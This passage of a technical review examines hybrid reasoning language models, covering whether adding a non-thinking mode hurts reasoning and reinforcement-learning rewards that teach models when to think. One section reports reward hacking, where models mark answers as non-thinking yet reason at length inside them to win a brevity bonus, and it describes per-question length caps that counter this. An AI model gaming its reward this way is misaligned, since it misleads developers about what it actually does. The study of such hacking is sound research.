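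The corresponding 95% interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 3, so the AIME result can't establish that the hybrid reasons worse or rule out a serious loss. Repeated sampling also doesn't add new problems to the test. The gap is 1.2 problems out of 30, and the hybrid might score higher on another year's exam.

The gap, if real, may come from a shortage of thinking examples, as in the group's ratio experiment, rather than from the second mode. The hybrid trained on about 44,000 thinking examples, little more than half as many as the thinking-only model. To separate the two explanations, the next table sorts the Qwen models from the group's scale and ratio experiments by their approximate number of thinking examples, with the thinking-only model last.

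| Thinking examples | Non-thinking examples | MATH500, thinking mode | AIME 2024, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 9,000 | 83.2% | 18.3% |
| 16,000 | 64,000 | 83.1% | 20.6% |
| 22,000 | 18,000 | 85.5% | 19.3% |
| 27,000 | 53,000 | 84.7% | 25.0% |
| 44,000 | 36,000 | 85.9% | 27.7% |
| 53,000 | 27,000 | 86.6% | 31.3% |
| 78,000 | 62,000 | 86.6% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0 | 86.7% | 33.3% |

AIME accuracy rises almost steadily with the number of thinking examples, regardless of the number of non-thinking ones. The hybrid trained with 78,000 thinking examples did at least as well as the model trained only on 80,000 thinking examples. This is the best evidence so far that adding a non-thinking mode does little or no harm to a Qwen model's thinking mode, as long as the developer doesn't remove thinking examples to make room for non-thinking ones.

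On MATH500, the two models trained on more non-thinking than thinking examples scored about a point below the trend, so a lopsided mixture may slightly lower scores. The comparison in the last two rows may be slightly unfair, because the hybrids in this table started from the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B and the thinking-only model may have started from the base version. The paper is inconsistent about which version that model started from.

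Llama-3.1-8B is the main exception. After the group's combined recipe, its thinking mode scored 80.5% on MATH500, while the thinking-only Llama scored 87.3% with traces a quarter shorter. That gap is too large to be sampling noise on 500 problems. On MMLU-STEM, however, the hybrid Llama beat the thinking-only model by 12 points, 78.9% to 67.0%. The hybrid Phi-4 lost nothing on MATH500 and gained 23 points on MMLU-STEM. Training on short solutions to mathematics problems is unlikely to have improved scientific reasoning by that much. More likely, the thinking-only models differ from the hybrids in another way, perhaps in how well they handle multiple-choice questions. If so, the loss on MATH500 may also have another cause.

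Merging affected the non-thinking mode much more clearly. On MATH500, the hybrid's non-thinking answers were 24 points more accurate than those of the non-thinking-only model but seven times as long, and they contained 64,622 reflection words, while the other model's answers contained none. The hybrid may have written a full-length trace in about three out of five answers and a short solution in the rest. A 62% share of long answers would produce the mean of 2,971 tokens, and the number of reflection words is 61% of the thinking-mode count. Answers of middling length throughout could also produce these averages.

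The hybrid's non-thinking results on AIME are best ignored. The paper reports identical accuracy and length, to the second decimal, for the hybrid and the Qwen model trained with the combined recipe, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. It would also be strange for the hybrid to average 2,971 tokens on MATH500 but only 854 on AIME, where the problems are much harder.

### Fusion Bench

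*Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and Bloem, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result. The researchers held the number of thinking examples at 1,500 and varied only the number of non-thinking examples, from 375 to 6,000. The thinking examples were DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of competition-style mathematics. The non-thinking examples came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with solutions a few lines long.

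The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B at each of seven ratios in three orders: thinking examples first, non-thinking examples first, or the two interleaved. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. They ran every combination three times and tested it on 375 problems from each source. The table gives averages over the three orders.

| Thinking to non-thinking | Non-thinking examples | Accuracy, thinking mode | Response length, thinking mode | Accuracy, non-thinking mode |
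|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 375 | 22.4% | 6,999 | 68.5% |
| 3:1 | 500 | 22.2% | 6,847 | 68.0% |
| 2:1 | 750 | 21.6% | 6,227 | 69.6% |
| 1:1 | 1,500 | 19.2% | 5,679 | 68.3% |
| 1:2 | 3,000 | 18.9% | 5,481 | 68.7% |
| 1:3 | 4,500 | 19.8% | 5,582 | 70.5% |
| 1:4 | 6,000 | 19.9% | 5,688 | 70.1% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that adding non-thinking examples degrades the thinking mode. Thinking-mode accuracy fell from 22.4% at the highest share of thinking data to 19.9% at the lowest, but almost the whole drop occurred between 750 and 1,500 non-thinking examples. Quadrupling the non-thinking data beyond 1,500 examples raised accuracy slightly.

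The drop is small, but it doesn't look like noise from training. All nine combinations with 750 or fewer non-thinking examples scored at least 21.2%, and all twelve with 1,500 or more scored at most 20.8%. This split would be very unlikely if the amount of non-thinking data made no difference. We can be less sure how far the drop extends to other problems, because every combination was tested on the same 375 problems. The average difference between the two groups is about 2.6 points, or ten problems, and a single score on a test of this size has a standard error of two points.

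"Degrades" is also a strong word for what happened. At the 1:1 ratio, the extra non-thinking examples reduced the thinking mode's improvement, but all three training orders still left it more accurate than in the untuned Qwen3-4B. Since Qwen3-4B already had both modes, the experiment measures how a hybrid model responds to a little more training in each. It can't measure how adding a non-thinking mode would affect the thinking mode of a model that lacks one.

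The order of training made hardly any difference to the thinking mode. Averaged over the ratios, accuracy was 20.2% with thinking examples first and 20.8% in the other two orders. Even when the last 6,000 examples were all non-thinking, the model still scored 18.8%, so it had not lost the ability to reason at length the way some models do after other kinds of fine-tuning.

The paper also reports a correlation of −0.58 between accuracy in the two modes, based on data aggregated over the three orders, and interprets it as a tension between them. Across the 21 separate combinations, the published averages give a correlation of only −0.16. If the aggregated figure uses one point per ratio, it rests on seven points, and the correlation would need to be about 0.75 in size to pass the usual test of significance. Average non-thinking accuracy also ranged only from 68.0% to 70.5%, so there was little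 of it to gain or lose in a trade-off with thinking-mode accuracy.

#### Tokens or characters

The paper gives lengths without a unit. Its thinking examples have a mean length of 11,877, and the researchers cut training sequences off at 5,120 tokens. If that mean length were in tokens, a typical example would lose more than half its text, including the closing marker and the answer, and the model would be learning from incomplete traces.

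The lengths are almost certainly in characters. The researchers limited thinking-mode responses to 5,120 new tokens, yet the mean response length reaches 7,081 in one combination, which is impossible in tokens. The shortest GSM8K example also has a listed length of 298, but the sample printed in the paper, a question about selling clips to friends, has fewer than 400 characters including its prompt and solution, which is far fewer than 298 tokens. At three or four characters per token, the average thinking example is 3,000 to 4,000 tokens long and fits within the limit. Only the longer ones, which reach almost 55,000 characters, lost their endings.

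The low accuracy is a more serious problem. The test problems come from a sample that the researchers had limited to easy ones, which a 72B model solved more than 96% of the time. Qwen3-4B solved only about a fifth of them, although Wang and colleagues report that it scores 92% on MATH500 and 62% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode. The limit on response length can't explain most of this, because responses that reached it would have been around 15,000 characters or longer, well over twice the average. The scoring rule may have contributed, because it required the model's boxed answer to match the reference exactly, and a correct answer in a different notation could count as wrong. A change of two or three points in such a low score may reflect how the model finishes and formats its answers as much as how well it reasons.

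The two kinds of training data also differed in difficulty, with easy problems in every non-thinking example and harder ones in every thinking example. Thinking-mode responses became shorter at the same point that accuracy dropped, which could mean that practice on short solutions shortened the traces. But practice on easy problems might have had the same effect even if those examples had included traces. The number of training examples also grew from 1,875 to 7,500.

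Of the three sources of evidence, I would put the most weight on Wang and colleagues' comparison with equal numbers of thinking examples. Qwen's own figures come from a much stronger model and a production pipeline, but they don't separate the effect of adding the new mode from the effect of adding new tasks. Fusion Bench suggests that non-thinking data can slightly hurt reasoning even when no thinking data is removed, though its unusual scores make the size of the effect uncertain. None of this evidence suggests a large, unavoidable loss of reasoning ability.

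### Qwen splits its models and merges them again

Qwen nevertheless abandoned the hybrid design within three months. Between 21 and 30 July 2025, it released separate non-thinking ("instruct") and thinking versions of its 235B and 30B models, under the label 2507 (Willison, 2025). Neither version can switch modes.

Qwen's documentation attributes the change to "input from the community and insights from further research" but gives no results from that research. Fla reports in a short news item, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 debuts with improved training and abilities*, that the company expected separate training to improve quality. The newsletter Interconnects offered an outsider's explanation at the time, which was that the savings from serving a single model don't justify the technical difficulty of training a hybrid.

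Junyang Lin, Qwen's former technical lead, gives a fuller account in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, where he says the main difficulty is the data. Companies that use an instruct model for rewriting, labelling or extracting information want short, predictable and cheap answers, while a thinking model should use more tokens and explore alternatives when a problem is hard. Lin argues that without careful curation, merged data makes both modes mediocre. The thinking becomes "noisy, bloated, or insufficiently decisive", and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger against the quality and diversity of its data. He adds that many customers wanted cheap instruct models for large batches of work and had little use for a hybrid.

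We can't tell from the new thinking models how much the merger had hurt the thinking mode, because Qwen also changed several other things. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, notes that the context length, the amount of text the model can handle at once, grew to 262,144 tokens. April's model could handle 32,768, or 131,072 with an extension technique. The model card, quoted by tosh in *Enhancements in Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 for Improved Reasoning*, also mentions "an increased thinking length". A model with three more months of development and longer traces would probably have scored higher even if it had stayed a hybrid.

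Qwen kept the split in Qwen3-Next, which has a separate thinking model, but returned to a hybrid with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Qwen's platform documentation lists Qwen3.5 among the models that let users turn thinking on or off for each request, with thinking on by default, and its sample code sets the same switch for the later Qwen3.6-Plus. The small 2B model, however, has thinking off by default, according to the model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*. Like the split, the return to hybrids is not a clean test of how combining the modes affects thinking, because Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* also describes a new architecture that handles images as well as text.

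A company's product decision is weak evidence about what merging does to reasoning. Qwen's developers had seen internal comparisons that outsiders have not, so their decision to split the modes suggests that the first merger had disappointed them. But they could have split them because the thinking mode had suffered, because only the instruct mode had, or because customers preferred a cheap model without a switch. Other companies combined the modes that same year, and Lin mentions Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen's return to hybrids shows that it didn't regard the problem as permanent. Lin's account fits the experiments best if we read it as saying that a merger can go badly when the training examples are poorly chosen, and that the loss isn't inherent in having two modes.

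Lin also thinks a merged model should offer more than a simple on/off switch. The Qwen team's original goal in early 2025 was a model that would judge from the prompt how much reasoning a question needed, then answer at once or think at length.

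## Rewards that teach a model to choose its mode

A model that chooses its own mode has to recognise which questions it can answer without a reasoning trace. Supervised examples teach this poorly, because the right mode depends on what the particular model can already solve. Most researchers instead use reinforcement learning, with a reward that somewhat favours answering without a trace. The first token of the response often determines the mode. In DeepSeek's distilled models, a response skips the trace if it begins with the closing thinking marker, and otherwise includes one.

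### Why a correctness reward is not enough

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $a_T$ in thinking mode and $a_N$ in non-thinking mode, and chooses non-thinking mode with probability $p$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is $J = p\,a_N + (1-p)\,a_T$. The network sets $p$ through an internal score $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training pushes that score in proportion to

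$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(a_N - a_T).$$

If both modes solve an easy question every time, the last factor is zero, so training does not push a model that always thinks to stop doing so. If thinking is one point more accurate, training favours it, even if it uses thousands more tokens. The factor $p(1-p)$ is also a problem, because it is close to zero when the model nearly always picks one mode and so hardly ever samples the other.

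DeepSeek's distilled models start in that position. When *AdaptThink* trained one with ordinary GRPO, the model produced only thinking responses and could learn only from those. Its responses on MATH500 first shortened to about 3,500 tokens, as it dropped the ones that would hit the length limit and earn no reward, and then grew longer again.

### How a preference for brevity becomes mode collapse

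Even a small penalty for length, the obvious remedy, can favour non-thinking responses on most questions because they are so much shorter. The 1.5B DeepSeek model in *AdaptThink* averaged 658 tokens on MATH500 without thinking and 4,887 with it. Early in training, the model hasn't yet learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, so $p$, the probability of answering without thinking, rises for all of them. This leads to mode collapse, in which $p$ approaches 1 and thinking responses disappear from the training data, along with the evidence that hard questions need them.

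Training can collapse into either mode. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who introduce a method called AutoThink in *Learning When to Think*, first tried a reward of 2 for a correct answer without thinking and 1 with it, and −1 for a wrong answer without thinking and 0 with it. The model quickly settled on always thinking. When they added a length penalty, it settled on never thinking.

GRPO can also make a small length penalty much stronger than the developer intended, just as it magnified the small leakage penalties in *Beyond Correctness*. When every rollout is correct, dividing by the standard deviation can make a slight discount for length count as much as the difference between right and wrong. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026; an unrelated paper with the same short title) therefore subtracts the mean but skips the division.

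When all rollouts for a question use the same mode, they earn the same mode bonus, and subtracting the mean reward cancels it. A model that has collapsed into one mode therefore gets no signal from the bonus to use another.

### A bonus for not thinking

*AdaptThink* starts from a constrained goal: use non-thinking mode as often as possible, provided that accuracy stays at least as high as the original model's. In practice it turns the constraint into part of the reward. The advantage of response $y$ to question $x$ is

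$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is non-thinking}] + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's average score on that question over 16 responses sampled before training. The bonus $\delta$ works as an exchange rate. At the default of 0.05, skipping a trace is worth five percentage points of accuracy.

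To make sure that both modes appear, the method fixes the first token of every training response. Half the responses begin with the closing thinking marker and half with a word such as "Alright", which starts a trace. Training then favours non-thinking mode on a question only if

$$a_N + \delta > a_T \quad\text{and}\quad a_N + \delta > \bar R_{\text{ref}}.$$

The next table works this out for two questions with invented accuracies, at $\delta = 0.05$.

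| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in thinking mode | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy in non-thinking mode | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Original model's accuracy | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Mean advantage, thinking | 0.97 − 0.96 = +0.01 | 0.60 − 0.58 = +0.02 |
| Mean advantage, non-thinking | 0.05 + 0.95 − 0.96 = +0.04 | 0.05 + 0.25 − 0.58 = −0.28 |
| Favoured mode | Non-thinking | Thinking |

On the easy question, non-thinking mode would remain the better choice as long as its accuracy stayed above 0.92. On the hard question, the bonus would have to exceed 0.35 for non-thinking mode to be the better choice.

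If the formula's accuracies for a question are zero in both modes, a wrong answer still earns 0.05 without a trace and nothing with one. Training then favours a quick wrong answer, which saves tokens but means that a skipped trace doesn't always indicate an easy question. This may explain why the trained 1.5B model skipped thinking on 40% of its AIME 2024 responses, while the 7B model did so on only 6%. Before training, the smaller model solved 29% of those problems and the larger one 54%.

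The team trained the 1.5B model with several bonuses. Changes in accuracy and length are relative to the original model in thinking mode, averaged over GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024.

| δ | Non-thinking, GSM8K | Non-thinking, MATH500 | Non-thinking, AIME 2024 | Accuracy (points) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 0.2% | +5.5 | −33% |
| 0.02 | 76% | 63% | 21% | +2.9 | −39% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 77% | 40% | +2.4 | −53% |
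| 0.1 | 92% | 90% | 84% | −0.5 | −65% |

The paper's main result is the third row, a gain of 2.4 points with less than half the tokens. But the same training without a bonus, shown in the first row, gained 5.5 points. The bonus therefore reduced the gain by about three points, which the comparison with the untrained model doesn't show. With $\delta = 0.1$, accuracy fell below the original model's, so training with a fixed $\delta$ doesn't guarantee that the constraint in the stated goal is met.

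The first row also weakens the case against correctness rewards somewhat. When the training data was forced to include both modes, a reward for correctness alone taught the model to skip thinking on most GSM8K problems and almost never on AIME. Its non-thinking answers on GSM8K started out nine points less accurate than its thinking ones, so they must have improved during training. At least for this model, having too few samples of the second mode seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of a bonus.

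Other rewards weigh accuracy against brevity differently. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) gives full credit for a correct short answer, slightly less for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer. The last column of the next table follows from the expected reward in each mode. For *AdaptThink*, this calculation leaves out the comparison with the original model.

| Method | Thinking, correct / wrong | Non-thinking, correct / wrong | Non-thinking favoured when |
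|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaptThink* | 1 / 0 | 1 + δ / δ | $a_N > a_T - \delta$ |
| Thinkless, by Fang and colleagues | 1 − γ / −1 | 1 / −1 | $a_N > (1 - \gamma/2)\,a_T$ |
| AutoThink, by Tu and colleagues | 1 / 0 | 2 / −1 | $a_N > (1 + a_T)/3$ |

Under AutoThink's reward, non-thinking can be the better choice on easy questions even when it is much less accurate than thinking, but on hard questions it must be more accurate. If thinking is 97% accurate, non-thinking needs only 66% accuracy to earn the higher average reward, which is 31 points lower. If thinking is 30% accurate, non-thinking needs 43%. On an unsolvable question, AutoThink gives thinking the higher reward, while Thinkless gives both modes the same reward.

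All three rewards depend on answers that a rule can check. For a general assistant, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, take another route. They work at ByteDance, where a 15B model labelled each training question in advance as needing a trace or not. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{base}} - \alpha_1 P_{\text{miss}} - \alpha_2 P_{\text{over}} - \gamma P_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ measures the quality of the response. Each $P$ is 1 or 0 and marks a missing trace, an unnecessary trace or a formatting error. By varying $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the team produced four models. The one that thought most often wrote a trace for 68% of responses and averaged 64.4 on 15 benchmarks, while the one that thought least often wrote a trace for 43% and averaged 59.7. A model that always thought scored 65.0, and one that never did scored 47.7. Reducing the share of responses with a trace from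 100% to 68% therefore lowered the average by only 0.6 points, but reducing it further to 43% lowered the average by another 4.7. On ByteDance's own user traffic, where most requests are simpler, the share went as low as 3%, and responses were 69% shorter.

### Training the mode token separately

Even a well-chosen reward can fail if it reaches the mode token unevenly. Fang and colleagues use two special first tokens, one for short answers and one for long ones. A warm-up stage teaches the model to obey them by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long responses and a small mathematics model's short ones. In the form of GRPO they started from, each response's loss is an average over its tokens. If the response has one mode token and $T$ answer tokens, and $\ell_t$ is token $t$'s contribution, the average is

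$$\frac{1}{T+1}\,\ell_0 + \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t.$$

The mode token $\ell_0$ has a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token answer and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one, so the short response moves the mode choice ten times as far as the long one with the same advantage. In the team's run with this loss, the model produced fewer than ten long responses within 120 training steps, although it sampled 1,024 responses per step.

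Their decoupled loss gives the mode token a fixed weight:

$$\alpha\,\ell_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

This raises the mode token's weight for responses of more than 1,000 tokens and lowers it for shorter ones. The main effect is to give the token equal weight in both modes. With the new loss, the model at first thought more often, because long responses were more accurate, and then less often as its short answers improved. With a much larger weight of 0.5, the model learned to choose a mode too quickly. It sorted questions by how well it could answer them at the start, before training could improve its short answers.

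The trained 1.5B model thought on 13% of GSM8K problems, 52% of MATH500 and all of AIME. On MATH500 it used 2,555 tokens instead of 5,675 and scored 81.8%, against 86.1% for the original. More than half of that loss came from the warm-up, after which long responses scored only about 83%. On AIME, accuracy hardly changed, but responses shrank from 18,063 tokens to 7,099. Since the model thought on every AIME problem, that saving came entirely from shorter traces, not from choosing a mode.

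Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, go further and give the mode token a reward of its own. For each question, the model writes the same number of responses in both modes. With $\bar R_T$ and $\bar R_N$ as the average scores of the two groups, a response $o$ in mode $m$ receives two rewards:

$$r_{\text{inter}}(o) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if mode } m \text{ has the larger of } \bar R_T \text{ and } \bar R_N + \delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

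$$r_{\text{intra}}(o) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o \text{ is the best response in its own mode}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GRPO turns each into an advantage. The within-mode advantage applies to every token, while the between-mode advantage applies only to the token that opens the response:

$$A_t = A_{\text{intra}} + \mathbb{1}[t \text{ is the mode token}]\cdot \alpha\, A_{\text{inter}}.$$

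When no rule can score a response, a trained reward model can, so the method also covers ordinary chat. But the method ignores how much higher one mode's average score is. Half the responses always belong to the winning mode, so $A_{\text{inter}}$ is always +1 or −1. The team used a margin $\delta$ of 0.2 and four responses per question, two in each mode. On a question with a checkable answer, each mode's average is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1, and the margin affects which mode wins only when the two averages are equal.

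With so few samples, the wrong mode often wins. On the hard question from the worked example, non-thinking mode would win or tie about 39% of the time. On average, training would still push the model toward the right mode, but it needs many questions for the errors to cancel out.

The team measured the result with "Hybrid Accuracy", the share of questions on which the model chose the mode that scored better when it tried both. If the scores were nearly tied, the mode with the shorter response counted as better. On MATH500, reinforcement learning raised Hybrid Accuracy from 34% to 72% for the 7B model and from 41% to 54% for the 1.5B model. Before this training, the 7B model thought on most problems at every difficulty level, so not thinking was probably the better choice on about two thirds of the problems. A model that never thought might therefore score between 60% and 70%, which makes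 72% a modest success. Jiang and colleagues report in conference slides that the trained models used about a quarter fewer thinking tokens than versions that always think.

Sometimes the best way to preserve a model's ability to choose its mode is to exclude that choice from further training. Lou and colleagues trained their model on mathematics problems, nearly all of which benefit from a reasoning trace. Afterwards, the model thought on every one of 1,000 everyday prompts, though only about half needed a trace, so it picked the right mode on only 51%. When the team masked the loss on the first token after the opening thinking marker, which decides whether a trace follows, the model picked the right mode on 81%.

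*AdaThinking-E* (2026) also trains the mode token separately from the other tokens. Its model had learned both modes from supervised examples, but during reinforcement learning it began answering everything without thinking. To fix this, *AdaThinking-E* trained the mode token with a signal based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, while the other tokens kept their usual advantages.

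### Keeping both modes in use

A developer can also correct the mix of modes directly. Tu and colleagues begin every trace with an ellipsis, which makes the untrained model sometimes close the trace at once and sometimes reason in full, so both modes turn up without forcing. The first of AutoThink's three stages then penalises whichever mode takes up more than half of a batch. If a share $s$ of the responses are thinking ones, the penalty factor for thinking is

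$$d = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\ 2(s - 0.5))\bigr).$$

At $s = 0.8$, $d$ is 0.6, so the reward for a correct thinking response falls from 1 to 0.4 and the reward for a wrong one falls from 0 to −0.6. Non-thinking rewards don't change. The second stage removes the penalty, and the third adds a reward for shorter correct answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.7%, and its responses shrank from 10,633 to 5,108 tokens.

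An even split is a convenient but arbitrary target, since the right share depends on the questions. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) instead compares how often the model uses each mode with how accurate that mode is, and penalises a mode when the other is more accurate but underused. Raw accuracy can mislead here, because as a model learns to choose well, it sends the easy questions to the fast mode, which then looks more accurate even if it is worse on any given question. AutoThink's final model got 90% of its non-thinking answers on MATH500 right and 56% of its thinking ones.

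Kassenaar and colleagues train three modes, called NoThink, Short and Long. A correct NoThink answer starts at 1.3 points and a correct Short answer at 1.2, and both lose value with every token. A correct Long answer is always worth 1. A correct answer therefore earns the most in NoThink up to about 800 tokens, in Short from there to 3,000, and in Long beyond that. During training, a NoThink answer that runs past 1,024 tokens counts as wrong, as does a Short answer past 3,000. A balance term also adjusts the advantages, but only by favouring correct answers in underused modes and discouraging wrong answers in overused ones.

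After 90 steps, the 1.5B model chose NoThink for about 20% of training responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%, and the Long share rose steadily with difficulty. On MATH500 it used 41% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the original. The team removed the length discounts at step 60 and phased out the balance term by step 85 to check that the split could last without them. The caps alone kept the modes distinct for only the last five steps, too few to show that the split is stable.

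### Reward hacking of the mode label

All these rewards depend on which mode a response used, which is usually identified from the first token. A model can therefore choose the non-thinking label, reason at length in the visible answer, and get both the accuracy of thinking mode and the bonus for skipping it. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. It causes the same thinking leakage seen in supervised hybrids, but here the reward encourages it. In the earlier formula, $a_N$ rises towards $a_T$, so the non-thinking label becomes the better choice on every question.

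Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this happening over time in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*. They trained a 1.5B model with AutoThink's original four-value reward and checked its non-thinking answers for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These words appeared in 4% of the answers after 100 steps, 18% after 300 and 94% after 500. The answers to training questions also became much longer, so the change wasn't only in style. When Gan and colleagues tested AutoThink's own first-stage model on AIME 2024, its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses.

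The final AutoThink model still has the problem to some extent, and Tu and colleagues list reward hacking among its limitations. One of their tests suggests that the trained model can do most of its reasoning either before or after the marker that closes its trace. When they forced it to close the trace immediately, it averaged 50.9% with 4,722 tokens, compared with 51.7% with 5,108 tokens when it was free to choose. Before training, the same model had lost 11 points without its trace.

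Besides the bonus, a correctness reward also encourages reasoning in the answer, because that reasoning raises accuracy. In tests by Gan and colleagues, the AdaptThink model trained with no bonus wrote non-thinking answers averaging 3,246 tokens. *AdaptThink* reports little hidden reasoning. Words such as "wait" appeared in 8% of the 1.5B model's non-thinking answers, no more than before training. Its test set included many grade-school problems, where a model has little to gain from reasoning in the answer.

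Kassenaar and colleagues found another version of the problem on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could choose between two modes, Short and Long, and received extra reward for correct short answers. Responses labelled Short averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those labelled Long, and the model collapsed to one label within 50 steps in every configuration. It settled on Long when there was no extra reward and on Short when the extra reward was too large. Longer reasoning hardly helped on these puzzles, so behaviour and accuracy were the same under both labels, and the model had nothing to learn from the choice.

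### A separate cap for each question

A token limit on non-thinking answers would stop a model from hiding a long reasoning trace in them, but no single limit suits all questions. In *AdaptThink*'s measurements, the original 7B model averaged 682 tokens on GSM8K with a full reasoning trace and 1,929 tokens on AIME without one. A 600-token cap would catch a typical hidden trace on GSM8K but reject most direct answers on AIME, while a 2,000-token cap would allow typical direct answers on AIME but miss almost every hidden trace on GSM8K. Kassenaar and colleagues use fixed caps for a different purpose, to make the brief modes fail on hard problems so that the model keeps using Long. Under their caps, a 900-token trace on a simple problem still passes as NoThink.

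Gan and colleagues set the limit from the model's own thinking-mode responses. After a trace, the model writes a clean solution, and this should be about as long as a direct answer to the same question. For question $x$, let $M_x$ be the set of thinking-mode rollouts and $h(y)$ the number of tokens after the closing marker in rollout $y$. The cap is

$$L_x = \omega \cdot \frac{1}{|M_x|}\sum_{y \in M_x} h(y), \qquad \omega = 2.$$

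The factor of two leaves room for normal variation. If none of the rollouts used thinking mode, the cap is 1,000 tokens. Thinking responses earn the usual 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A non-thinking response within the cap earns 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and one that exceeds the cap earns −2 even if its answer is correct.

In one of the paper's examples, a question about a continued fraction, the original model wrote a 1,342-token trace followed by a 479-token solution, which would set the cap at 958 tokens. The trained model's direct answer is 579 tokens, which fits under the cap, but a copy of the trace would not.

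With the cap, words typical of reasoning appeared in 5% of non-thinking answers after 500 steps, compared with 94% without it. The next table gives the paper's results for 1.5B models trained from the same original model, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks that include AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens, all responses | Tokens, non-thinking responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 12,736 | – |
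| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 |
| AutoThink, final stage | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 |
| Thinking-Based Non-Thinking | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 |

The new method cut tokens by 54% and raised accuracy by four points. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 46.2%, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained.) On the 7B model, tokens fell by 52% and accuracy rose by about one point. Thinkless gave even shorter non-thinking answers, but it needed about two million warm-up examples, roughly 50 times the size of the reinforcement learning data. On GPQA Diamond, which is far from the mathematics it trained on, the new 1.5B model used about half as many tokens as the original and scored one point lower, a difference of two questions.

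The evidence that a cap prevents hacking is strong, because the comparison changed only that part of the reward. There is weaker evidence that the cap must vary by question, because Gan and colleagues did not train a version of their own method with one fixed cap. They instead compare their method with AdaptThink, which they describe as using a uniform limit. But AdaptThink also uses a different bonus and sampling method, and its May 2025 paper describes no separate limit for non-thinking answers.

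Most of the saving also comes from shorter thinking traces rather than from skipping thinking. The trained 1.5B model skipped thinking on fewer than 2% of AIME responses, 11% to 29% on the other benchmarks, and about 13% on average. Even if every skipped trace would have been of average length, skipping would account for only about 1,300 of the 6,800 tokens saved per response. The reward never directly penalises a long trace, but the length limit in training probably explains part of the shortening. The limit was 16,000 tokens, and the original model's responses on AIME 2024 averaged almost 17,000, so many of its traces would have reached the limit before producing an answer and received no reward.

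## Whether trained mode choice beats a fixed mode

A developer who doesn't want to train a switcher can leave thinking on for every question, leave it off, or ask the model in the prompt to decide. A trained switcher can improve on these options by saving tokens, picking the questions where thinking helps, and keeping the quality of its thinking as high as before. The evidence for token savings is good. There is much less evidence that trained models pick the right questions, and little on the quality of the thinking that remains.

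### Fixed modes against a prompt

Ning and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with six hybrid models and five benchmarks. Four of these are familiar, and the fifth, Codeforces, consists of competition programming problems. They tested three ways of switching:

- Prompted choice uses a system prompt that tells the model to leave its thinking block empty for simple problems, keep it brief for medium ones and use it fully for complex ones.
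- Routing asks the model to rate the question in a separate call, and software then sets the mode.
- Retrying answers without thinking first, then discards that answer and starts again in thinking mode if the model seemed uncertain.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B before any training.

| | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Published average | Mean tokens |
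|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 21.6% | 23.5% | 40.9% | 16.4k |
| Never think | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 42.4% | 5.5k |
| Prompted choice | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 47.6% | 12.4k |
| Routing | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 29.9% | 29.2% | 44.1% | 14.3k |
| Retrying | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 45.8% | 21.2k |

Every published average is ten points lower than the mean of the five scores beside it. The five scores for always thinking, for example, have a mean of 50.9%. The error is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the differences between methods.

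Prompted choice beat always thinking by 6.7 points and used 24% fewer tokens. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the lead is probably real. The individual AIME scores are much less certain. For example, the retrying method ended up answering all 30 AIME problems in thinking mode, so it should have matched always thinking, but it solved 19 problems and always thinking solved 21.

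The comparison came out differently for other models. (Their averages may contain the same ten-point error.)

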